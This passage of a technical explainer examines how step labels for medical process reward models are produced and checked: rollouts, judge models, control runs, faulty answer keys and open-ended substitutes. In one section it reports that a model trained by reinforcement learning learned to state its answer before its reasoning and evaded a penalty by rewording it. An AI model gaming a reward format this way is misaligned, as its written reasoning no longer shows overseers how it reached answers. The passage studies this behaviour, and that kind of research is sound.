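They tested this in mathematics against human labels. With rollouts from Qwen2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, the F1 score of the hard labels rose from 0.521 to 0.685 when the same model acted as judge. With rollouts from a smaller model specialised in mathematics, it rose less, from 0.698 to 0.731. A PRM trained on the corrected labels was also better at finding errors, with an average F1 of 44.3 instead of 30.4. Even after correction, the labels from the 7B model differed from the human ones on nearly a third of steps.

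Self-correction is hard to detect partly because a completer can avoid an error without mentioning it. Suppose a step in the gout chain falsely claims that this patient's kidneys can tolerate indomethacin. Of eight rollouts, four retract the claim and choose prednisone, two choose prednisone without comment, and two choose indomethacin. The original soft label is 0.75. Counting the four retractions as misses lowers it to 0.25, which is much better for a false step, but the hard label is still 1 because two rollouts chose prednisone without comment.

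The judge would miss the allopurinol claim even more easily, because a rollout can choose prednisone without mentioning allopurinol again. Xie and colleagues' method can remove hits that depend on correcting an error, but it can't find errors that a rollout can leave uncorrected and still reach the right answer.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

A model can also choose an answer without reasoning and write the reasoning afterwards. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw this in *Med-RLVR* while training a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, on MedQA by reinforcement learning. The model had to write its reasoning in one section and its answer in another. It earned 1 point for the correct letter, 0 for a wrong letter and −1 for breaking the format.

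At first the model did not follow the format. It then learned to, writing at great length before becoming more concise. Next, it began to open its reasoning with a sentence like "The correct answer is C", followed by a brief justification. Later, it sometimes wrote its analysis before the reasoning section and put only the answer inside. By the end it had mostly returned to reasoning within that section, but some responses still revealed the answer early.

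The researchers tried to penalise early answers, but the model still gave them in different wording. They saw similar behaviour in a 7B model. They suspect the short list of options is the cause, because nobody had reported the behaviour in mathematics or programming. They didn't test this by removing the options. The model also didn't learn to check its own work, unlike models trained in a similar way on mathematics.

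Despite this, the model roughly matched a conventionally trained model on MedQA and beat it by about 8 points on health questions from another benchmark, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have had no reason to worry.

When a chain states its answer early, the labels on later steps are almost meaningless because they reflect which letter came first. If the first step of the gout chain is "The answer is D", nearly all rollouts from every later prefix will end on D. The false claim about allopurinol will then get a label close to 1, as would any other sentence in its place. If the first step names C instead, even a sound explanation of the risk to the kidneys may get a label close to 0.

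To test for this, a developer can change the letter in the early statement and leave the rest of the chain unchanged. Suppose the chain now opens with C but still argues for prednisone. If the rollouts switch to C, they are following the letter, and the labels for the later steps are worthless. A developer can also delete the early statement, using a program to find fixed phrases such as "the answer is". Experience with *Med-RLVR* suggests that such a program will miss some of these statements, so someone should also read a sample of the chains.

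### Evidence that makes no difference

Some exam questions come with an image that the candidate is supposed to interpret. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues gave two models 171 such questions from the Spanish exam, with the right image, with no image, and with an image from a different question. The table shows how often the models were correct.

| Model | Right image | No image | Wrong image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
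| Gemma-3-27B | 67.8% | 69.6% | 67.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 62.6% | 64.9% | 63.2% |

The differences could be due to chance, and the confidence intervals suggest that the right image improves accuracy by at most about 3 points. Changing or removing the images altered 13% to 20% of the answers, so the models didn't ignore them completely, but about as many answers got worse as got better. The models got more than half of the questions right under all three conditions, and in that sense those questions were answerable from the text.

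Images do help on some other tests. In *MedQA-MM*, 13 open-model configurations averaged 62.6% on six sets of image questions when given the images, text and options, and 54.0% when given only the text and options. The images therefore added almost 9 points, but most of the score didn't depend on them.

A step that misdescribes an image can therefore get a high label. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) found many such cases in *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, an early study of GPT-4V, a 2023 model that could read images. They gave the model 207 image questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and had physicians check its reasoning. GPT-4V answered 81.6% correctly, compared with 77.8% for physicians who couldn't look anything up.

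GPT-4V's explanations for 35.5% of its correct answers contained at least one flaw. The description of the image was wrong or incomplete in 27.2% of all correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the recalled medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognize that two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, came from the same disease.

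These rates depend partly on the rater. One physician rated each question in the main analysis, and when others rated 34 of the questions, agreement about the image descriptions was only moderate. GPT-4V is also long out of date. But the study shows why matching the keyed answer is poor evidence that a step describes an image correctly, because the patient's history may be enough to reach the answer.

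The same test works on text. A developer could delete the sentence about kidney disease from the gout question and run the completer without giving it any steps. Indomethacin would then be a reasonable choice, so a completer that had been using the kidney disease should pick it more often. If it chooses prednisone as often as before, it probably wasn't using the kidney disease.

### Changing the answer

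The tests so far keep the correct answer the same. Changing it can show whether a completer works through the case or only recognises it. The test by Bedi and colleagues replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", so a completer that has memorised only the word "prednisone" has no option to match it to.

Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options and had a judge model mark the free-text answers. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and each of the twelve models lost between 24 and 40 points. The two medical models, MedGemma 4B and 27B, lost the most.

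Part of this drop occurs because some questions make no sense without their options. About a fifth of the MedMCQA questions that Mantha counted contain words such as "except" or "not", and a question about which statement is false has many correct answers once the statements are removed. The judge's marking seems reasonable, since an expert agreed with 49 of the 50 verdicts they reviewed. On MedBullets, which consists of patient cases, the drop was still close to 28 points, so the options evidently help models a great deal even when the question describes a patient in full.

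Griot and colleagues have used questions about invented medicine. No model can have learned facts about a made-up disease, so if a model scores above chance on such questions, and the questions don't supply the facts, its score must come from the wording or the options.

For step labels, the most informative change is one that makes the step matter. Suppose the gout question changes to this:

> The attack has now settled. Which of the following drugs would be most appropriate to lower his uric acid over the long term?

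The patient and the five options stay the same, but the key is now A, allopurinol. Probenecid also lowers uric acid, but it works poorly when kidney function is this low. The claim that kidney patients must never take allopurinol now rules out the correct answer. If the completer follows the claim, its hit rate will drop to near zero and the step will get a bad label. If it still chooses allopurinol, it is correcting the step, and its rollouts won't reliably expose this kind of error. If it answers prednisone, it may have memorized the original question.

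This test is laborious because, for each claim, a clinician has to find a question whose answer depends on it and check that the question has only one correct answer. That is realistic for a small test set but not for tens of thousands of steps.

### Control runs

Before labelling a whole dataset, a developer can run the completer on a sample of questions under the conditions in the next table and compare the results with the usual rollouts, which start from unaltered prefixes.

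| Control run | Input to the completer | What a high hit rate suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No prefix | Stem and options, without any steps | The completer doesn't need the steps |
| Prefix from another question | Stem and options, then steps about a different patient | The completer ignores the steps it continues from |
| Deliberately false step | The usual prefix, with one claim made false | The completer ignores or corrects errors |
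| Options only | Options, without stem or steps | The options give the answer away |
| Reworded stem | The same medical facts in new words, with the options shuffled | The answer doesn't depend on exact wording or position |

The steps from another question should contain no option letters, because the completer may copy one. Even without letters, irrelevant steps can lower the completer's hit rate just by confusing it, so a high hit rate in this run is more informative than a low one.

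Suppose that on the gout question the completer reaches the keyed answer in 75% of its usual rollouts, 70% with no prefix and 70% with steps about a patient with pneumonia. The steps then add almost nothing to its accuracy. It may be relying on what it learned about treating gout in training, but its labels can't show which steps are sound.

The options-only and reworded runs help explain why the completer reaches the keyed answer. If the hit rate is 20% from the options alone and stays at 70% after rewording, the completer probably knows how to treat gout or remembers the substance of the case. A fall to 40% after rewording would point to memorised text, a clue in the original wording or a preference for a certain answer position. To tell these apart, the developer can reword the stem and shuffle the options in separate runs.

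The run with a false step is closest to the labels' intended use. It works best with pairs of steps, one sound and one false, such as "Indomethacin could further damage his kidneys" and "His kidneys can tolerate indomethacin". The developer counts how often the sound version gets more hits than the false one. With eight rollouts each and the hit rates from the start of this section, the sound version gets more hits 99.9% of the time if no rollout bypasses the step, but only 68% of the time if 80% of them do.

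The sample should also include false claims that don't affect the answer, like the one about allopurinol. Results for these should be reported separately from results for errors that rule out the keyed answer, because a combined score could hide poor performance on the errors that don't affect the answer.

All this takes little compute compared with labelling. Five control runs on 200 questions, with eight rollouts per question, come to 8,000 rollouts, about a thousandth of the 8.5 million needed to label 15 chains for every question in MedQA's training set. With 200 questions, each hit rate has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points, even if the eight rollouts for a question are always identical. The developer should draw the questions before applying a filter like the one in MedS3. That filter removes questions whose rollouts all succeed, which are the ones where a completer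 is most likely to be bypassing the steps.

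## Finding sound steps that the answer key marks wrong

A false step can get a good label if the completer bypasses it. The opposite error, a false negative, occurs when the rollouts from a sound step don't end on the keyed option. The completer may fail to finish a hard question, the key may be wrong, or the question may have two defensible answers.

### How a sound step gets a low label

Suppose that a share $r$ of the rollouts from a sound step reach a medically correct answer, and that a share $s$ of those pick the option in the key. The other rollouts hit the key at a rate $g$. The expected soft label is

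$$v = r\,s + (1-r)\,g.$$

Normally $s$ is 1, because the keyed answer is the correct one. It drops when two options are defensible, and it is 0 when the key is wrong.

The table applies this to step 1 of the gout chain, which correctly diagnoses gout. The weak completer usually goes on to choose indomethacin. In the third row, the exam also offers a steroid injection into the toe joint, and the successful rollouts split evenly between that and prednisone. In the last row, the key mistakenly lists indomethacin. The final column assumes eight independent rollouts.

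| Situation | $r$ | $s$ | $g$ | Soft label | Hard label of 0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Able completer, correct key | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.92 | Almost never |
| Weak completer, correct key | 0.1 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.12 | 35% |
| Able completer, two defensible options | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.6% |
| Able completer, wrong key | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 85% |

A wrong key can lower a sound step's label below that of a worthless one. A worthless step that leaves the completer guessing evenly among five options has an expected soft label of 0.20, ten times that of the sound diagnosis. A PRM trained on such a question would learn to score the worthless step higher.

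Sound early steps are especially likely to be marked wrong when the completer is weak, because it still has most of the reasoning to do. Yun and colleagues raised this objection to rollout labels in medicine and tested it against clinicians' judgement.

### A comparison with clinicians

The researchers' test used six questions from the training data for Med-PRM, their process reward model. Llama 3.1 8B answered three of them correctly more than 10% of the time, and the researchers called these easy. Its accuracy on the three hard questions was below 10%. Each question had five reasoning chains, for a total of 180 steps.

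Two senior medical students independently marked every step as 1 or 0, and a physician with four years of clinical experience reviewed all their marks and settled the disagreements. They also gave a 0 to any step that depended on an earlier critical error. Yun and colleagues then calculated how closely each kind of automatic label correlated with the human labels. In the table, 1 means a perfect correlation and 0 means none. The judge is a language model that reads the steps.

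| Questions | Soft labels | Hard labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Hard | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The three methods did about equally well on the easy questions. On the hard ones, the rollout labels matched the human labels much less closely, while the judge's labels matched them almost as closely as before.

The sample is very small. Each half has only three questions, so one unusual case could change the results a lot. If each half contained 90 independent steps, the 95% interval on hard questions would be about 0.14 to 0.51 for the soft labels and 0.59 to 0.80 for the judge. But steps in the same chain depend on each other, and so do chains about the same patient.

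Part of the drop also comes from the study's design. If a completer almost never finds the answer, nearly every step gets a soft label at or close to zero, and labels that vary so little can't track the variation in human marks. This is a defect of rollout labels, but the size of the drop depends on where the researchers set the cutoff between easy and hard questions.

A model that scores below 10% does worse than blind guessing, so it isn't guessing evenly among the options. Either it picks a wrong option more often, or the key is wrong and it picks the right one more often. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is correct, because Yun and colleagues don't report checking the keys of the six questions.

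### The Graves' disease example

One MedQA training question shows the problem. A 46-year-old woman has had double vision and eye pain for two weeks. She has also lost weight, sweats more than usual, and has a fast pulse and an enlarged thyroid gland. Her eyes bulge, her upper lids are drawn back, and she can't turn both eyes inward to focus on something near. The question asks for the most likely cause of her eye complaints.

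She has Graves' disease, in which the immune system makes the thyroid overactive and can also attack the tissue behind the eyes. The keyed answer is C, a build-up of glycosaminoglycans (large sugar molecules that hold water) in the eye socket. The most tempting distractor is E, overactive sympathetic nerves to the muscle that lifts the upper lid. Any overactive thyroid can cause this nerve overactivity, which explains the drawn-back lids but not the double vision.

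Yun and colleagues show four steps of a chain that ends on E:

| Step | Content | Soft label | Judge | Clinicians |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | The symptoms together point to a disease affecting several body systems. | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | The eye signs are typical of bulging eyes, which often accompany thyroid disease. | 0.125 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | The likely cause of the eye complaints is increased sympathetic activity. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
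| 6 | The overactive nerves pull back the lids and stop the eyes converging, so the answer is E. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two steps would help a doctor reach the diagnosis. They get low soft labels because the completer almost always goes on to make the mistake in step 5. Hard labels would mark step 2 as good and step 1 as bad, although clinicians accepted both. A soft label of 0.125 means that one rollout in eight reached the answer in the key, so a single rollout could account for the difference.

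An outcome reward model would do no better, since it would learn to reject the whole chain. The judge had a passage from a medical reference explaining that drawn-back lids can occur with any overactive thyroid, whereas double vision points to the eye disease specific to Graves'. With that passage, it could reject step 5 for its content without rejecting the earlier steps.

### What the judge receives

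For each question, a search program retrieves passages from clinical guidelines, textbooks and two other medical collections. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads as many of them as fit, together with the question, the keyed answer and the whole reasoning chain. It gives each step a 1 or a 0. Labelling the entire training set cost about $20.

The key therefore still affects the labels. The judge's prompt, which Yun and colleagues published, describes the task as assessing the quality of "wrong solutions". The judge must give a 0 to reasoning that is incoherent or lacks a medical basis, or to any explanation that doesn't match the keyed answer. In the Graves' example, the judge evidently applied the last rule only to the steps that supported E. The key also affects which passages the judge receives, because the search query during training is a chain that reached the keyed answer.

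A correct key gives the judge useful information that the completer lacks, but a wrong key can lead the judge to reject sound steps. The method is therefore much better protected against a weak completer than against a faulty key. If the gout question listed indomethacin as correct, the prompt would require a 0 for step 4, which recommends prednisone. Step 1 would probably keep its good label, since a diagnosis of gout fits either drug.

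It is also unclear how the researchers labelled chains that reach the keyed answer. For each question, they kept up to two such chains in the training data, or as many as there were incorrect chains if that was more. But the only labelling prompt in the paper is the one about wrong solutions, and there is no separate rule for correct ones. The researchers may have given the judge the same prompt for every chain, which would have misdescribed the correct ones. Or they may have marked every step of a correct chain as good, which would give the false claim about allopurinol a good label without any check. Anyone who reuses the method should settle this first, because the comparison with clinicians has no separate results for chains with correct answers.

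### How often the key is at fault

Some wrong keys are plain mistakes. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example from another medical dataset, a question about which cranial nerve is associated with chewing. The key lists the ninth nerve, but the fifth controls the chewing muscles. Rollout labels would mark a true statement about the fifth nerve as wrong and a false one about the ninth as correct. For that paper, medical students removed items like this before any models were tested.

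Other questions lack the information needed to work out the answer. A physician who reviewed samples for *Medmarks* (2026) found a MedQA question that depends on a missing electrocardiogram. In a MedMCQA question about the right blade angle for a dental procedure, the four options read only "A", "B", "C" and "D". Reasoning steps can't help much on such questions, and a model that matches the key has either guessed or memorized the answer.

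*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Google's report on its Med-Gemini models, gives the best estimate of how common these faults are in MedQA. At least three US physicians answered each of the 1,273 test questions, assessed the keyed answer and noted any missing information. The researchers then repeatedly drew committees of three from the physicians' votes. When they counted only unanimous verdicts, 3.8% of the questions lacked information, 2.9% probably had a wrong key and 0.7% had more than one correct answer. Together, these make up roughly 94 questions if the three groups don't overlap.

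When the researchers used majority verdicts instead, they discarded up to 20.9% of the questions. The gap between 7% and 21% suggests that competent doctors disagree on many of the questions. If MedQA's training set is similar, about 300 of its questions have a wrong key by the strict standard.

Faults are more common among questions that models get wrong, and rollouts also produce the most low labels on these questions. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had two clinicians answer each of 319 MedQA questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had answered incorrectly according to the key. The clinicians could look things up and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. On 97 questions (30%), neither clinician chose the keyed answer.

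These 97 keys aren't necessarily all wrong. Most of the clinicians practised in the UK, where recommended treatment can differ from the US standards that MedQA assumes, and some of the questions were hard. The clinicians had also read GPT-4's answer, which may have swayed them. For the last 170 questions, the researchers warned them that the model did badly on this set. At least one clinician agreed with the key on 75% of questions after the warning, compared with 63% before it.

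A newer audit used models instead of doctors. In November 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 examine the keys of 612 questions: 445 on which their four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve models missed and 60 that all twelve got right. The auditor saw the question, the options and the key, but no model's answer, and chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, re-examined the 136 keys that the auditor had flagged and also rejected 125 of them.

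On 94 of the questions that every model missed, at least eight models chose the same answer. The reviewer upheld the flag for 59 of these and, for 45, gave the same answer as the models. This is weaker evidence than a physician's review, because the reviewer may share the models' misconceptions. Still, when strong models agree on an answer that the key marks wrong, a developer has good reason to suspect the key.

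Errors can also enter when someone copies the key into a dataset. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues compared two published sources of keys for the Spanish residency exam and found that they differed on 43 of 773 questions, 30 of them from the 2017 exam. When all four of their models gave the same answer to a question on that exam, it matched the key only 36% of the time, compared with 85% to 93% in every other year. Such a sharp drop in one year looks more like the result of a misaligned key than of unusually difficult questions. The researchers left the 2017 exam out of most of their analyses, along with all questions the examining commission had annulled.

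### Stronger completers and dropped questions

A stronger completer is the obvious remedy for hard questions. If it raises $r$ in the second row of the first table from 0.1 to 0.6, the soft label rises from 0.12 to 0.61, and the chance of eight misses falls from 35% to below 0.1%. But a stronger completer also corrects more bad steps, which creates more false positives.

When a question's key is wrong, a stronger completer gives sound steps lower soft labels. With $s = 0$ and $g = 0.2$, raising $r$ from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the soft label of a sound step from 0.18 to 0.02, because the completer finds the right answer more often and the key marks it wrong each time. As completers improve, faulty questions should therefore make up a larger share of their failures. Med-Gemini's mistakes were already disproportionately on questions that physicians had flagged.

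Dropping questions with no hits, as MedS3 does with all-wrong trees, removes some failures of both kinds, but one lucky rollout keeps a question in the data. The Graves' question had one hit after step 2, so this filter would have kept it and its low labels for two sound steps.

A better filter flags questions with hit rates below chance. Suppose a developer runs 40 rollouts from a five-option question without any steps. A completer that guesses at random will average eight hits, and it will get two or fewer less than 1% of the time. A count that low means that the completer favours an option the key marks wrong, so low labels on this question are weak evidence about the steps. The developer can set such questions aside for a stronger completer, a judge or a key review. Deleting them all would leave the PRM with few training examples of difficult cases, where it would be most useful.

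### A second source of labels

A judge can correctly label a sound step even when a bad completer fails to reach the keyed answer from it, because the judge doesn't need to finish the question. To keep the labels from depending on the key, a developer could run the judge twice, once with the keyed answer and once without. Steps that get the same label both times can go into the training data. A step that gets a 1 without the key and a 0 with it needs review, since the judge may have missed an error or the key may be wrong. Yun and colleagues didn't test a judge without the key, so we don't know how much of the judge's agreement with clinicians depends on having it.

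Clinicians are a second source of labels, but theirs also contain noise. In another part of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues had two medical reviewers check 2,383 sentences from model-written arguments about surgery. In 479 of those sentences (20%), only one reviewer reported a problem. For MedPRMBench, Zheng and colleagues had a different physician check the first one's work in 98.6% of review records. A second check takes more time, so it suits a test set or a sample of disputed steps better than a whole training set.

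Xie and colleagues use the PRM itself as the second source. Their check for self-corrections doesn't help with false negatives, because a rollout that fails later on provides no evidence that the earlier step was wrong. So they train a PRM on the existing labels and have it score every training step. Where its score $r_t$ differs from the label $y_t$ by more than a chosen threshold $\delta$, the score replaces the label:

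$$y_t^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } |r_t - y_t| > \delta,\\ y_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They then train again on the revised labels and repeat the process. In mathematics, this raised the PRM's average F1 at finding errors to 57.4, from 44.3 with the judge's corrections alone.

In medicine, the method could help with isolated mistakes. Suppose "needle-shaped crystals point to gout" has a label of 0 on one question because of a wrong key, but good labels on many others. The PRM might score it 0.9, and with a threshold of 0.5 that score would replace the 0. The method can't repair a mistake that recurs throughout the data. If the completer fails on nearly every question about Graves' eye disease, the PRM will learn to give sound steps about it low scores, and the bad labels will stay in place.

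### Reviewing the key

Only a review of the question itself can deal with a wrong key, but doctors don't have time to review every question. At 29 minutes per question, one clinician would need about 4,900 hours to review MedQA's training set. If models first picked out the most suspicious 5% of questions, reviewing those would take about 250 hours.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a review of this kind for a benchmark of medical calculations. Language models audited the reference answers and wrote a critique of each suspicious one. A physician then picked seven flagged cases from their own specialty and agreed with the critique every time. This is encouraging, but with only seven cases, the true agreement rate could be as low as about 65%, and the physician had read the critique before deciding. For an exam key, having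 the clinician answer first would be safer, as Google's physicians and the model auditor both did.

If the key is wrong, the developer can correct it and compare the stored rollout answers with the new key, without running new rollouts. If two options are defensible, the program can accept both. In the gout question with the added injection, this would raise the soft label of step 1 from 0.47 to almost 1. But accepting two of five options also raises the chance that a blind guess is accepted from 0.2 to 0.4, so the question becomes less useful for spotting worthless steps.

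A question that is missing an image or a laboratory result may have no correct answer. A sound chain of reasoning would then conclude that the information is insufficient, and it would be marked wrong whichever option the key gives. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* suggests rewarding a model for declining to answer impossible questions. Ordinary exams have no option for that, so the developer should remove the question or restore what is missing.

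## Labelling steps in open-ended cases without an answer key

Most clinical questions outside an exam have no answer key or listed options, so a rollout's answer can't be checked against a correct letter. If the gout question asked only how to treat the man's pain, a rollout might recommend prednisone, a steroid injection into the toe joint or a cautious dose of colchicine, and a doctor could defend any of them. The best choice also depends on the patient and the setting. Prednisone raises blood sugar, so badly controlled diabetes would favour the injection, but a small clinic may have nobody who can give it.

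Researchers have tried several substitutes for the answer key. The table lists them by how much reference material they need, from the most to none.

| Substitute | Material needed for each case | What a good label means |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' written reasoning | The answer and the reasons for it | The step matches a reason that clinicians gave |
| Errors inserted into good text | A complete text that developers assume is correct | Nobody altered the step |
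| A judge that compares answers | A reference answer | Rollouts from the step reach the reference answer |
| Probability of the answer | A reference answer | The step makes the reference answer more probable |
| Rubrics | None, if all cases share the same criteria | The step meets general criteria for good reasoning |
| Unsupervised scoring | None | A language model finds the step plausible |

### Clinicians' written reasoning

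In a case report, doctors describe an unusual patient, discuss the diagnoses they considered and explain how they settled on one. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) started with 98,994 open-access reports and kept the 28,313 that contained the word "differential", the medical term for a list of candidate diagnoses. A language model turned each report into a question that stops before the diagnosis, and listed the doctors' reasons separately. After two rounds of automatic filtering, 14,489 cases remained.

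Four physicians checked 100 of these cases and found no invented details in 98% of them. In 92%, the diagnosis was faithful to the report and a reader could reasonably infer it from the question. The listed reasons were faithful and clinically relevant in 93%.

Wu and colleagues then measured how many of the clinicians' reasons appeared in a model's reasoning chain. If $R$ is the set of reasons in the report and $T$ the set of reasons in the chain, the recall for that case is

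$$\frac{|R \cap T|}{|R|}.$$

The best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 64.2%. A judge model marked which reasons were present, and a physician who reviewed 89 of its decisions agreed with 84. The models often left out a candidate diagnosis or the finding that ruled it out. In one case of adult-onset Still's disease, an inflammatory illness, a model diagnosed Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection. The clinicians had rejected that diagnosis because the patient's rash was salmon-coloured and worsened with each spike of fever.

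Recall scores a whole chain and is hard to turn into step labels. A match with one of the clinicians' reasons is good evidence that a step is sound, but an unmatched step may be either false or a sound thought that the clinicians didn't write down. Wu and colleagues left out precision, the share of a model's reasons that appear in the report, because reports needn't list every reason. A developer should therefore treat unmatched steps as unlabelled rather than bad.

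Recall also does not penalize false claims. Suppose a clinician's account of the gout case gave four reasons: the crystals point to gout, the clean Gram stain makes infection less likely, indomethacin could harm the kidneys, and prednisone is safer for them. The gout chain covers three of the four and scores 75%, with or without its false claim about allopurinol. A longer chain has more chances to mention a reason, and across the models Wu and colleagues tested, recall correlated with length at 0.79.

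Case reports are also limited as training data because doctors write them after they know the diagnosis, so the reasoning may look tidier than it was at the time. The dataset covers diagnosis but not treatment, and each question presents the patient at a single moment, so it doesn't show how doctors revise their ideas as results come in.

Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had ten medical experts write step-by-step solutions to 500 difficult questions instead of extracting the reasoning. The questions also cover treatment, prognosis and ethics. The dataset, MedThink-Bench, can be used to measure how much an expert's reasoning helps a judge model. When the judge was given the expert steps, its scores correlated with human experts' scores at 0.68 to 0.87, depending on which model had written the reasoning being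 scored. Without them, the correlation was 0.01 to 0.27.

The judge without expert steps also scored the twelve models far too high, giving them averages between 0.82 and 0.91, while the human experts gave them between 0.45 and 0.76. Small judges scored too high even with the expert steps. On the same set of chains, three judges with 8 billion parameters or fewer gave averages of 0.70 to 0.89, while seven larger judges gave 0.52 to 0.55. A developer who used a small judge to save money would probably label too many steps as good.

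One question describes a man who develops pneumonia a week after entering hospital and asks for the most likely bacterium. Llama 3.3 70B chose the wrong one but matched two of the expert's three steps, which an outcome label would have hidden. It scored two out of three even though it described a normal adult white-cell count of 8,900 per cubic millimetre as slightly elevated.

The time experts need is the main obstacle to using their reasoning for training. The judge assessed a model's chains in about 5 hours, compared with about 62 for the human experts, but the experts first had to write the 500 solutions. MedQA's training set has about 20 times that many questions.

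### Errors inserted into good text

A developer can also take good text and damage some steps on purpose, which gives each step a label because the developer knows which ones changed. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) used this method on doctors' consultation notes in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*. Some clinics now use language models to write these notes from recordings, and the researchers wanted a PRM that could check them.

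The researchers took 1,272 synthetic conversations between doctors and patients, each with a note written by Google's Gemini Pro 1.0, and treated the notes as correct. A later Gemini model wrote plausible errors, which physicians on the team inspected before the researchers swapped them into the notes. Some errors contradicted the conversation, some introduced things nobody had mentioned, and some were too vague to be useful. The researchers also deleted steps to create omissions, and ended up with 9,680 damaged notes with almost five errors each. They paraphrased some of the correct sentences as well, which should make it harder for a PRM to find the errors by spotting rewritten text.

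The researchers count each sentence and the name of each medical problem as a step. They also add a "completeness" step after each problem and another at the end of the note. A completeness step gets the bad label if something is missing. This would be useful in medical reasoning generally, because an omission has no sentence of its own for an ordinary step label to mark. For example, the gout chain never considers whether the joint might be infected, and a completeness step at the end could record that.

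The PRM was very good at finding planted errors but much less good at predicting which notes physicians prefer. In 80 test cases, it picked the undamaged note over the damaged ones 98.8% of the time. In another 80-case test, it picked the note physicians preferred out of three 56.2% of the time, compared with 50.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 33% for random choice. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the PRM is about 45% to 67%. The 56.2% is also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers reported the version of the PRM that did best on this same test.

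Physicians may prefer a note for its style, so 56.2% isn't a direct measure of soundness. But when Wang, Gao and colleagues used each of several versions of the PRM to select the best of 2,000 notes, and physicians compared the selected notes, greater accuracy at either finding planted errors or predicting preferences led to better notes. Predicting preferences appeared to matter more, so real notes evidently have faults that differ from the planted ones.

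Inserting errors leads to two new kinds of mislabelling. First, any mistake already in the original text gets a good label because nobody altered it. Second, a note counts as correct if it matches the conversation, even if the medical advice was wrong. If a doctor told the gout patient to take indomethacin, the step that accurately recorded this would be labelled correct.

The method would suit medical reasoning better if it started from chains that physicians had approved. A sound chain might include the statement that doctors usually start allopurinol at a low dose in people with kidney disease. Replacing it with "patients with kidney disease must never take allopurinol" produces a step whose correct label is known to be 0, although the final answer is still prednisone. Rollouts are worst at catching errors like this, which leave the final answer unchanged. MedPRMBench, the physician-reviewed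 test set, also uses planted errors. It is still unclear whether a PRM trained on planted errors would detect the errors that models make on their own.

### A reference answer without the options

A developer can make exam questions open-ended by hiding the options and keeping the keyed answer as a reference. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) did this in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* because they thought a short list of options made guessing too easy. They began with 192,000 questions from the training sets of MedQA and MedMCQA. They removed short questions, questions that three small models all answered correctly, and questions that asked for the incorrect option. They then used GPT-4o to remove questions whose answers might be ambiguous or not unique, and to rewrite the remaining questions, about 40,000, without options.

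The uniqueness filter keeps only open-ended questions with a single right answer, which makes grading possible but removes many of the cases that make open-ended medicine difficult. The gout question might well fail the filter, since prednisone is only one of several reasonable treatments when no answer choices are listed.

Some exam questions can't be answered without their options. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) describes a collection of more than 38,000 questions and makes a question open-ended only if its text alone is enough to answer it. If the options are combinations of numbered statements, the model must instead list all the true statements. These and similar changes apply to 68% of the questions.

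Developers can also turn the answer options into questions, as *FEVO* (Pang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) did with finance exams. For example, a question about how to start allopurinol in kidney disease would expose the false claim in the gout chain.

Without answer letters to match, the grading program has to recognise a correct answer in different words. Chen and colleagues hand-checked 200 verdicts from the two stages of their training. Searching the response for the exact reference answer gave the right verdict 70.5% of the time in one stage and 74.5% in the other, while GPT-4o was right 96.5% and 94.5% of the time. For the gout patient, the exact search could accept "avoid prednisone" because it contains the correct drug name.

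A judge's mistakes affect the labels in much the same way as lucky guesses. Suppose that a share $q$ of rollouts give a correct answer, that the judge accepts correct answers with probability $a$, and that it accepts wrong ones with probability $f$. The expected soft label is

$$v = q\,a + (1-q)\,f.$$

If $f$ is 0.05, a worthless prefix with no correct rollouts has an expected soft label of 0.05, compared with 0.20 for blind guessing among five options. With eight rollouts and independent mistakes, it gets a hard label of 1 about 34% of the time, compared with 83% for blind guessing.

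The more answers a model can try, the more likely a judge is to accept a wrong one. Chen and colleagues used their judge to build whole reasoning chains, not to label steps. A model revised its answer until the judge accepted it, with up to twelve answers per question. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect answers and its mistakes are independent, it has a 46% chance of accepting at least one of twelve incorrect answers. A model then rewrote each successful search as a single smooth chain, so a developer who wanted to label its steps would have to find the abandoned ideas inside it.

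Removing the options also makes questions much harder for the completer. Nananukul and Kejriwal saw accuracy fall by more than 30 points on average. *ROUNDS* (November 2026) tested seven models on five datasets, and all seven did worse on every dataset when they had to name the diagnosis themselves. On one set of skin cases, average accuracy fell from 79.7% to 44.3%. The drop varied between specialties. Qwen3-4B, a small model, fell from 79.0% to 25.0% on the skin cases but lost only 16.6 points on MedQA.

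Some of the accuracy lost by removing the answer options came from guessing and elimination, so the drop is partly good for step labels. But developers will often need a stronger completer to keep sound steps from getting low labels.

### The probability of the reference answer

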